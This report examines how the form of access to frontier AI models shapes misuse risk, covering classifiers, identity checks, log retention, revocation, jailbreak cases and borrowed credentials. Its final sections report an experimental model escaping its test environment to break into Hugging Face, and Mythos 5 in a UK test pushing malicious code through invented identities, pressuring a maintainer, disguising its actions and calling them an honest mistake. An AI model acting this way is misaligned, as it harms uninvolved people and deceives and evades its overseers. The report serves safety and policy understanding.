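# How the form of access changes the misuse risk of sharing frontier AI models with partners

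## Four ways to share a model and who controls what in each

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers of these models often give partners access to versions that the public cannot use, or cannot use in full. A partner is an outside organisation that the developer has chosen and checked before giving it access, such as a software firm that wants help finding flaws in its code or a testing organisation that wants to know what a model can do before its release.

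Sharing a model carries a risk of misuse because many dangerous abilities are also useful. For example, a model that finds security holes for a program's owner will also find them for a thief. The risk depends on the partner, the model, and the form of access, meaning the technical and contractual way the partner gets to use the model. The developer can run the model on its own computers and answer the partner's requests, or it can hand over the whole model. Two common arrangements lie between these extremes.

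### Weights and the protections around them

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) defines as the values that specify how an input becomes an output. To run a model, a computer loads the weights into memory, converts the user's text into numbers, and uses the weights in a long series of calculations that produces the next fragment of the answer. It repeats this process until the answer is complete. Training is the earlier and far more expensive process that sets the weights, and further training can change them.

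Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, and the developer may never find out. The computing power can be expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) priced the hardware for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta (one whose weights anyone can download). At reduced numerical precision, the model needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. At its original precision, the chips cost about $300,000. Hobbyists rarely have that much money, but many companies and governments do, and others can rent the chips from a cloud provider.

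Developers protect a model against misuse in three layers. The innermost is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples until it tends to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for working malware. This training changes the weights, so every copy of the weights includes its effect, but anyone who can change the weights again can undo it.

Developer-side safeguards are separate from the model's weights file. They include classifiers, which are smaller models that check requests or answers and can flag or block them, along with logs, limits on the number of requests, and checks on who is behind an account. They work because every request passes through computers that the developer controls. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) considers shipping a filter with a model that runs on the user's hardware. A developer can do this, but the users whose requests the filter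 should check would then own the machine it runs on.

The outermost layer is the contract. It can forbid certain uses and require the partner to protect its passwords, report incidents and delete the model when the agreement ends. A contract deters organisations that have money and a reputation to lose. But it cannot block misuse by itself, and the developer can act on a breach only after discovering it, which is hard without logs. Brammer expected all rules and safeguards to become harder, and perhaps eventually impossible, to enforce as access deepens.

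### The four forms of access

With application programming interface (API) access, the partner's software sends requests over a network to a model running on computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls. The partner receives only the model's answers. Fine-tuning access lets the partner train the model further on its own data. The partner uploads examples, the developer's computers run the training and store the altered copy, and the partner sends requests to that copy.

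In an on-premises deployment, the model runs inside the partner's own or isolated systems, which may be air-gapped (cut off from outside networks). The partner's staff can use the model, but the contract forbids them to read, copy or alter the weights, and technical barriers may also hinder them. Weight transfer removes those barriers by giving the partner a usable copy, which it can run, copy and retrain.

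| Form of access | Who runs the computers | Who holds the weights | Who sees the requests | Who can change the model | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Developer or its cloud provider | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, at any time |
| Fine-tuning access | Developer or its cloud provider | Developer | Developer, which can also see the training data | Developer, and the partner through training jobs that the developer accepts | Developer, at any time |
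| On-premises deployment | Partner, or a host of isolated systems | The file sits on the partner's side, behind barriers | Partner; the developer only if the partner sends it records | Developer, by supplying updates; the partner only by breaking the barriers | Developer in part, for example through a licence that expires |
| Weight transfer | Partner | Partner | Partner | Partner | Partner; the developer has only its legal rights |

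The biggest change in the table is between the second row and the third, where the partner, rather than the developer, starts to control the computers that run the model. In the first two rows, the developer can carry out revocation (ending a partner's ability to use the model) by refusing the next request. From the third row on, it needs either the partner's cooperation or a mechanism it built in beforehand. Shevlane discussed one such mechanism, a software key that stops working after a set date, and judged it likely to be less secure than the equivalent in the cloud. He saw no way for the developer to directly monitor how people use a model on their own machines.

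Fine-tuning access and on-premises deployment weaken different safeguards, so they do not fit neatly on a single scale from less access to more. A partner with fine-tuning access might remove the model's refusals, its innermost safeguard, but the safeguards around the model stay in place and the developer can still read every request. On-premises deployment does roughly the reverse, since the model might refuse as reliably as before while nobody outside the partner monitors its use. Which is riskier depends on how well the remaining safeguards work.

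### From publishing models to structuring access

These distinctions grew out of a debate among AI researchers over which models, code and methods to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane thought this question was too narrow. A model's weights are a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, but they are also a tool when run on the right computer. A developer can therefore give people limited use of the tool while keeping the file.

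Shevlane called this structured access and gave it two aims, which are to prevent harmful use and to prevent users from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. Without the second, the first would soon fail, since users could train the model to stop refusing, or one approved customer could build a copy for everyone else. Even through an API, users can reproduce some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Shevlane suggested quotas on requests as a check on that.

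Shevlane's case against relying on selective publication rested partly on DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Microsoft worried about offensive output, so it released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users then either could not generate any text or found substitute code online and had a fully working model. Withholding the code had not separated good uses from bad ones. Information also passes easily from one recipient to the next, and the giver cannot take it back. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a shorter piece by Shevlane, connected this with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent they are already irreversible. A developer that has kept the weights can still withdraw the model or limit what it offers.

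Structured access concentrates power in the developer, which may also have a commercial interest in selling the service. Shevlane raised this objection and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for who gets what access. That is a fair reply in principle, but a partner would still depend on whoever controls access, and some partners ask for the weights for that reason.

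In December 2023 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published Brammer's "gradient of access", which replaced the choice between open and closed with seven levels. These are a fully closed model, a published technical paper, an API that returns only answers, an API that also reveals some of the model's workings, downloads for approved applicants, downloads for anyone, and full openness. The study concluded that the risk of malicious use rises along the gradient. It drew on interviews, a survey, existing research and expert working group discussions, so the ranking is largely informed judgement rather than measurement. The gradient mainly covers how widely a developer releases a model. It has no separate level for fine-tuning through an API or for a protected copy on a partner's premises, the two cases where a developer and a partner have most to negotiate.

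Solaiman and colleagues argued in 2025 that release only partly determines who can use a model, because a model can be available to everybody and still be out of reach for most. They looked at access along three axes: resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability, and utility, which includes the languages a model handles. The cost of chips slows down a stranger who has downloaded a large model, but it hardly slows a partner that is a big company or government agency, and an intruder in that partner's network may find the model already running.

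### Who the partners are and why they want more

One group is companies that secure their own software, including the organisations that received a restricted model through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. An API is enough for much of this work, but a company may not want to send its unreleased source code to anyone, or may want a model trained on its own systems. Solaiman and colleagues list other reasons to host a model oneself, including a guarantee that the version stays the same, since models behind an API can change without notice.

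Government agencies have some of the same reasons, and those with air-gapped networks cannot reach an outside API at all. An agency may also dislike depending on a service that a private company can cut off. That control lets the developer prevent misuse, and Shevlane gave the example of denying access to governments that want AI for political repression. Other public bodies want access to test the model. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee that the company works with the UK's AI Security Institute on the safety and security of its models.

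Cloud resellers sell access to other companies' models from their own data centres, so they need the weights on their machines. Their customers have plain API access, while the reseller's position is closer to the third row of the table. The agreement between the reseller and the model's developer determines who checks the customers' requests.

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. OpenAI has supported such tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Evaluators now ask for access to more than a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that severe risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the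 model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a METR team. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in a secure on-site environment. Bringing evaluators to the model in this way can give them deep access without sending the weights anywhere. Shevlane had proposed a remote version for researchers who study a model's internals, in which they upload their analysis tool, the developer runs it on the model, and only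 the results go back.

### Where misuse comes from

Misuse is harm that people do with a model. Brammer calls risks that users drive "downstream" and risks that come from the developer's design and training choices "upstream". When a developer shares a model with a partner, the person responsible for misuse can be in one of three positions.

The first risk is that the partner organisation's leaders may decide to use the model for something the developer has forbidden, as when an agency that obtained it for defence uses it to attack. Checks before the deal and the threat of losing access can both help prevent this. The developer cannot expect the partner to help detect the breach, because the people who would have to report it are the ones committing it.

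A rogue employee acts against the wishes of both the partner and the developer. Vetting an organisation reveals little about its individual employees, who may number in the thousands, and a rogue employee's requests come from a legitimate account, mixed in with ordinary work. The partner has a motive to catch this person, and its records of who asked what may be the best evidence.

The intruder is an outsider who breaks into the partner's systems or gets hold of its credentials. Solaiman and colleagues list stolen and leaked API keys (the codes that identify an account) among the weaknesses of API access. The form of access matters a great deal here, because the developer can cancel a stolen key, while a stolen copy of usable weights keeps working for as long as someone has the machines to run it.

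Marginal misuse risk is the expected harm, counting both likelihood and severity, that sharing a model adds to what misusers could do with the tools they already have, such as search engines, ordinary hacking software and open-weight models. Brammer applies a related idea, "counterfactual possession", to published research, where the danger a paper adds depends on whether others could have learned the same thing by other legitimate means. Those who gain most from such a paper are skilled enough to apply it but not to have discovered it alone. Similarly, a leak from a partner adds little risk if criminals can already download a model that writes equally good malware, but it may add a great deal if the shared model is far ahead of anything available for download. Each stronger open-weight release raises the baseline, so an arrangement that carries a high marginal risk when the partner signs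 may carry a much lower one a year later.

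## What the developer can see, block and cut off through an API

With API access, the developer can check incoming requests and outgoing answers, and keep a record of both. For example, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 has strong safeguards to make it safer for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners.

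### The path of one request

Suppose a bank's security engineer asks the model to write code that exploits a flaw in the bank's own website, to find out how serious the flaw is. A thief could type the same request, so the developer first checks who is asking.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is for security professionals whose work the normal safeguards would block. Organisations must supply their legal name, address and registration number. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Since October 2026 the program has had three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access, the tier the engineer needs, adds authorised penetration testing (simulated attacks) and writing exploits. Specialized Access extends this to critical systems such as power grids. The last two tiers also require background checks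 and organisation-controlled devices. Red Team Access allows up to 75 approved users, and Specialized Access up to 25.

The identity check can distinguish an engineer from a thief, which no check on the wording can do. But it can't show what an approved person will do later, or whether someone else has taken over the account. To limit the damage from stolen API keys, Anthropic accepts only keys that expire within seven days for its Defense Access tier, and from 15 December 2026 it will accept none for that tier. Red Team and Specialized customers on Anthropic's own platform already have to turn API keys off.

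Next, an input classifier checks the request itself. Anthropic trains its cyber classifiers to sort requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, are daily work for professionals but closely resemble real attacks. Low-risk dual uses include scans of systems that anyone can reach over the internet, and benign uses include debugging. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block all prohibited and high-risk requests and, as a precaution, many low-risk ones. They would therefore block the engineer's request. Fable 5 would then notify the engineer and pass the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. On a model covered by Red Team Access, the request should go through.

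An input classifier works best on plainly worded requests. If a disguised request gets past it, the model may still refuse because of its training. That training can also cover subjects outside the classifier's scope. For example, Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover ordinary fraud.

An output classifier then checks the answer, which can be dangerous even if the request looked innocent. In June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. A request to fix software doesn't mention an attack, so the exploit code in the answer is the clearer warning sign.

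These checks each examine one exchange at a time, but some misuse is visible only across many. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until a version gets past the model's safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also consist of requests that each look routine. Anthropic therefore keeps prompts and answers for 30 days and scans them with automated systems. If these flag something, one of a small set of approved reviewers can read it, and a tamper-proof log records that they did.

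This later review can find patterns that the live checks miss, but only after the answers have gone out. The 30-day limit also helps attackers who work slowly. If someone spreads a campaign over six months, the log holds only part of it at any time, unless an earlier part was flagged and Anthropic kept it for longer.

### How accurate the classifiers are

A developer can make a classifier stricter, which blocks more attacks but also more legitimate work. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this the safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may unlock only behaviour within the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users.

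Anthropic's one published block rate for Fable 5 comes from the response to the Amazon report. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That is a good result, but the classifier was built for that technique, so the figure is a poor guide to how well it would block techniques that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic gave no matching false-alarm rate, saying only that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A block rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked every request would score 100%.

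Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. By 30 June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic reported that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, also found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. The company still expects that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and it thinks no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

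The harm from a successful jailbreak depends on what else attackers can use. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale on which a jailbreak scores zero if it takes an attacker no further than existing tools. Its example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find this flaw would have been serious then, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale applies the reasoning behind marginal misuse risk to one jailbreak rather than a whole model.

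Because the classifiers run on the developer's side, the developer can correct them after launch. For example, Fable 5 started with a very broad biology classifier; the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with advice from experts, adding detailed exemptions for harmless uses. If a developer had given partners the weights and a filter, it would have to persuade each partner to install the new version.

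The same control lets a developer make answers worse without blocking them. At launch, Fable 5 still answered requests about developing frontier language models, but Anthropic's interventions made it less effective on them without notifying users, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and after criticism it decided to make the restriction visible. A partner relying on a model to find flaws in its software would have good reason to worry about this practice, since a weakened answer could miss flaws and make the software seem safe.

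### What the developer loses sight of

Many companies used to buy API access under zero data retention, an agreement that the developer won't store their prompts or answers after processing them. Live classifiers still work, but the developer cannot look for patterns across weeks of use. Anthropic stopped offering zero retention as a standard option for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies a 30-day minimum retention period to every version of Mythos and Fable since then, on every platform that offers them.

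Stolen credentials were one reason for the change. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described cases where people stole or misused business customers' credentials. Such abuse is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. But banks, hospitals and law firms often have rules about who may see their data, and many struggled to use a model whose developer kept their prompts. Anthropic gave eligible customers a temporary exemption for Fable and worked with more than 100 customers on a longer-term solution, which it planned to roll out in phases from autumn 2026.

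Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which checks related interactions automatically and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of an alert. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can choose to share more if it wants to appeal.

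How much protection this loses depends on who is misusing the model. A bank that receives a flag about a rogue employee or a stolen password has a strong reason to act on it. But if the partner's own leaders approved the misuse, the flag goes to the people responsible. OpenAI's design handles this case better in theory, because OpenAI also learns that something happened, but it would have to decide whether to suspend access without reading the evidence.

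Resale through cloud platforms also moves the records away from the developer. In June, the security analysts at Securosis complained about terms on Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other companies' models. Under those terms, Anthropic held customers' prompts and answers for 30 days. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, later documentation for AWS's European cloud, AWS itself stores the prompts and answers for Fable 5 and 5.1 and does not share them with the model's developer. AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag.

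| Arrangement | Who keeps prompts and answers | Who reviews flagged use | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos or Fable directly from Anthropic, standard terms | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The content of flagged exchanges |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock, standard terms | AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS | No stored prompts or answers |
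| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer | Automated analysis, with no need for its staff to read anything |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer | The type and severity of an alert |
| Temporary zero retention on Fable | Nobody | Nobody | What the live checks catch |

Partners that want weaker cyber safeguards face stricter rules, with some exceptions. The Cyber Verification Program normally requires data retention, and customers who join through Google Cloud's Agent Platform have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic. But an organisation with an exemption from retention can use the program without it for internal work. On Bedrock, only organisations with such an exemption can currently join, so weaker safeguards are available there only to customers whose past requests nobody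 keeps. Anthropic says this is because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of flags that the program normally requires, although AWS's documentation mentions possible review by AWS staff.

The developer also sees less when a partner serves many users through one account. If a security firm builds a chatbot on a restricted model, the developer may receive requests from thousands of strangers under the firm's name. It cannot easily tell which requests come from the same person, and suspending the account cuts off everyone. Anthropic's program therefore limits what a partner's customers can do. The partner's staff may use the model on a customer's behalf, as long as they review the finished work and the customer never sees the raw output. A partner with Defense Access may also build a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model. Each service needs separate approval, and Anthropic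 does not yet accept products that let outsiders prompt the model. Anthropic can remove a partner for unapproved resale, but only if it detects the resale.

### Project Glasswing and the programs that followed

In April 2026, two months before these retention rules, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available and instead gave defenders a head start.

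The eleven launch partners were the cloud providers AWS, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model defensively, for tasks such as searching their own code for flaws, testing finished programs without the source code, and penetration testing. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens in its answers. They could use the model through Anthropic's API or Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Partners agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised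 a public report within 90 days. The announcement included no terms for monitoring the partners or keeping their data.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. For most of these partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so the partners' head start would be short.

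On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level cyber abilities to everyone, and that as far as it knew nobody else had either. Fable 5 came out a week later and avoided this problem by blocking the advanced vulnerability-finding and exploit work that partners used Mythos for. People who needed those abilities still had to go through vetting.

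In October Anthropic opened that vetting to many more organisations through the expanded Cyber Verification Program, and announced that Glasswing members would move to the program's Specialized Access tier. Anthropic and the US government review applications for this tier together. Within six months, a hand-picked group of about 50 partners had grown into a standing program open to applications. Even individual researchers can apply for Defense Access. This brings the model to more defenders, but leaves Anthropic with far more accounts to check and monitor.

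OpenAI has similar tiers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, names GPT 5.5 Trusted Access for Cyber and GPT 5.5 Cyber. RUSI noted that security researchers had complained that they did not understand what kind of access they had or how freely they could test a model. It wants developers to agree on shared criteria for who gets access and to offer some form of recourse to those they turn down.

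### Cutting off access

A developer can revoke API access for one user, a whole organisation or everybody. Under the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. If a Red Team customer on Anthropic's own platform adds more users than its tier allows, all its workspaces automatically lose the special access until the number drops. On Bedrock, AWS can suspend a customer that breaks the rules or fails to answer questions about its use.

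A full shutdown can take only hours. Anthropic received a US government order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, and by 12:25 am the next day Fortune was reporting that the company was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic described the models as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Blocking one account should be easier still. In most misuse cases the slow part is likely to be finding out that something is wrong, and the developer's logs matter more for that than its ability to cut off access.

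A developer can revoke access only as precisely as it can identify its users. The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans too. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when all of a partner's employees share one login.

The partner keeps anything it has already received. If the bank's engineer turns out to be a thief, suspending the account does not remove the exploit from the engineer's laptop. The partner also keeps any software it wrote with the model, and it can still train another model on saved answers (distillation).

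With Glasswing, the most sensitive material left after access ends is lists of software flaws. Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck in cybersecurity, because models now find them faster than people can fix them. A partner may therefore, at any time, hold details of many flaws that attackers could still use. For many of the unpatched flaws it had found itself, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which lets it prove later what it knew without revealing it now. A stolen list becomes less dangerous as software makers release fixes and users install them, whether or not the thief still has access to the model.

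A user whose access is revoked still knows about any software flaws they have already found. A developer that holds 30 days of the account's prompts and answers can work out what those flaws are and warn the makers of the affected software. If the customer holds the records instead, the developer needs help from a customer whose access it may have just revoked.

### The Fable 5 directive

The June shutdown is also the best evidence for partners' complaint that API access can disappear overnight for reasons unrelated to anything they did. The order was a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the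 United States. Americans lost access too, although the letter did not require it, because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The government had learned of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak shortly before. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the jailbreak added very little risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check the claim.

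The Trump administration lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to DW, he linked the decision, in a letter seen by Reuters, to Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic had also trained its new classifier, and it promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

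It is still doubtful that the government had the power to do this. US export rules cover the release of technology to foreigners, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that an API user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Commerce could argue that API access amounts to release because users might distill the model. The essay considers this argument weak because the rules do not treat merely potential access as a release. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce authority over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

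Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the sudden loss of access frustrated customers in the cybersecurity and technology industries. A partner outside the United States is more exposed, since its access depends on the US government as well as on the developer. RUSI expects such episodes to push other countries towards open-weight models or models of their own, which foreign officials cannot switch off.

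Anthropic responded that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would make sudden shutdowns rarer but could not rule them out, because a developer that can cut off a thief within hours can cut off an innocent partner just as easily. The practical remedy is a fallback model. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, and a partner can also arrange access to a second developer's model in advance.

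### When safeguards block defenders

Partners also complain that the safeguards block legitimate work, sometimes when it is urgent. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, the agent was an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from its testing environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, then tried to investigate it using frontier models behind commercial APIs.

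The providers' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards could not tell an incident responder from an attacker (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The model helped the team analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions in hours rather than the usual days.

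This looks more like a classifier error than a deliberate policy, at least by Anthropic's standards. Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and reverse-engineering malware among the benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers should allow. The error probably arose because the records of a break-in contain plenty of exploit code, which the classifiers are meant to detect. Hugging Face's experience suggests that the block did limited harm, because an open-weight model was good enough for the job. A defender facing a harder problem might not have that option.

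OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology, argues that the provider could have made a narrow exception if Hugging Face had been able to prove that the logs came from its own systems and that an authorised team was analysing them. OpenMined promotes its own technology for this and has not shown that it would have worked in time. Anthropic's Defense Access is a simpler version of the same idea, covering incident response and malware analysis for customers who have proved who they are. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, which is too slow for a company already under attack, so defenders need to apply beforehand. Approved users may still have some requests blocked.

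Hugging Face, quoted by SC Media, advised companies to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure before an incident, both to avoid a lockout and to keep the attacker's data and any stolen credentials from leaving the company. Better identity checks could prevent lockouts, but using an API would still mean sending the logs, and any passwords in them, to somebody else's computers.

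## How misuse still gets through API access

People can misuse a model through an API even when the weights never leave the developer. They can use somebody else's access, use an account whose safeguards the developer has lifted, or train another model on saved answers. There is a public case of each from 2025 or 2026, although in the case with lifted safeguards, the model caused the trouble without anyone asking it to.

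### Borrowed access

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos Preview, a small group of outsiders began using the model without permission. The group talked in a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members collected information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg first reported the unauthorized use on 21 April. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group proved its access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration.

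One member of the group that accessed Mythos without authorization had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work on behalf of an outside company, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*. The group then guessed Mythos's online location, using what it knew of Anthropic's other models and details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment startup. The group had previously accessed other unreleased Anthropic models.

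Anthropic confirmed much less than this. It told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' environments, and that it had no evidence the access had affected its own core systems or gone beyond that environment. The wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the problem from the journalists, though it may have known earlier and said nothing.

The access lasted at least two weeks. The group still had it when Bloomberg published, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so the April reports give no end date or explanation of how it ended. The group had used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks, and said it was motivated by curiosity. This is mostly the users' own account, which Anthropic could have checked against the prompts if it or the contractor had kept them.

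An identity check would not have caught this group, because the access it used belonged to someone Anthropic had approved. Other signs might have revealed the group, such as more people using the account than the contractor had assigned to it, or requests unrelated to the contractor's job. The simplest control is a list of which accounts may use which model. If the contractor's work did not involve Mythos, requests for Mythos from its environment should have failed from the first day, regardless of their content. The Next Web blamed the gap between the controls on Anthropic's own systems and those on the systems of a vendor holding credentials.

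David Lindner, chief information security officer at the security firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen". About 40 companies had the model, so he reckoned that thousands of people could probably use it. He also concluded that China must already have had access, but his only evidence was that a Discord group had managed it. His point about the number of users is stronger, since each additional user can lend out an account or lose a password. Anthropic later reduced this risk by limiting its most sensitive tier to 25 approved users per organisation. But if all of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations used their full allowance, about 5,000 people would still have access.

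Anthropic could undo most of the damage in a case like this by cancelling the credentials. It would have needed logs to trace any unpatched software flaws the group had found, and it did not introduce its 30-day minimum for keeping logs until June.

Cutting off a user also requires blocking every version of the model they can reach. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the older preview when Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 in June to comply with the US export order. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. A developer dealing with a borrowed account also has to check older versions and vendors' systems, or the borrower may move to one of them.

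### Access with safeguards lifted for a partner

Some partners can't do their work with the normal safeguards on. With classifiers running, an evaluator testing how well a model can attack a network would be measuring the classifiers as well as the model. Mythos 5 comes without Fable 5's classifiers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Without them, only the model's own training and any controls the partner has set up can prevent a harmful act.

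In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from one of them. AISI did 122 runs across seven models, with the developers' cyber classifiers off and internet access on, to give the models the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes this setup as its standard practice and a common one in the field.

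In 10 of the 122 runs, a model acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one long effort by Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that its target was downloading software from GitHub, a code-sharing website, and picked out a project there belonging to a developer who had nothing to do with the test.

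Mythos 5 submitted a change containing malicious code to a software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. An outside developer examined the code and warned publicly that it was malicious. The model then edited its earlier activity to look harmless and called the problem an "honest mistake", while trying to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never approved it. In another episode, an agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

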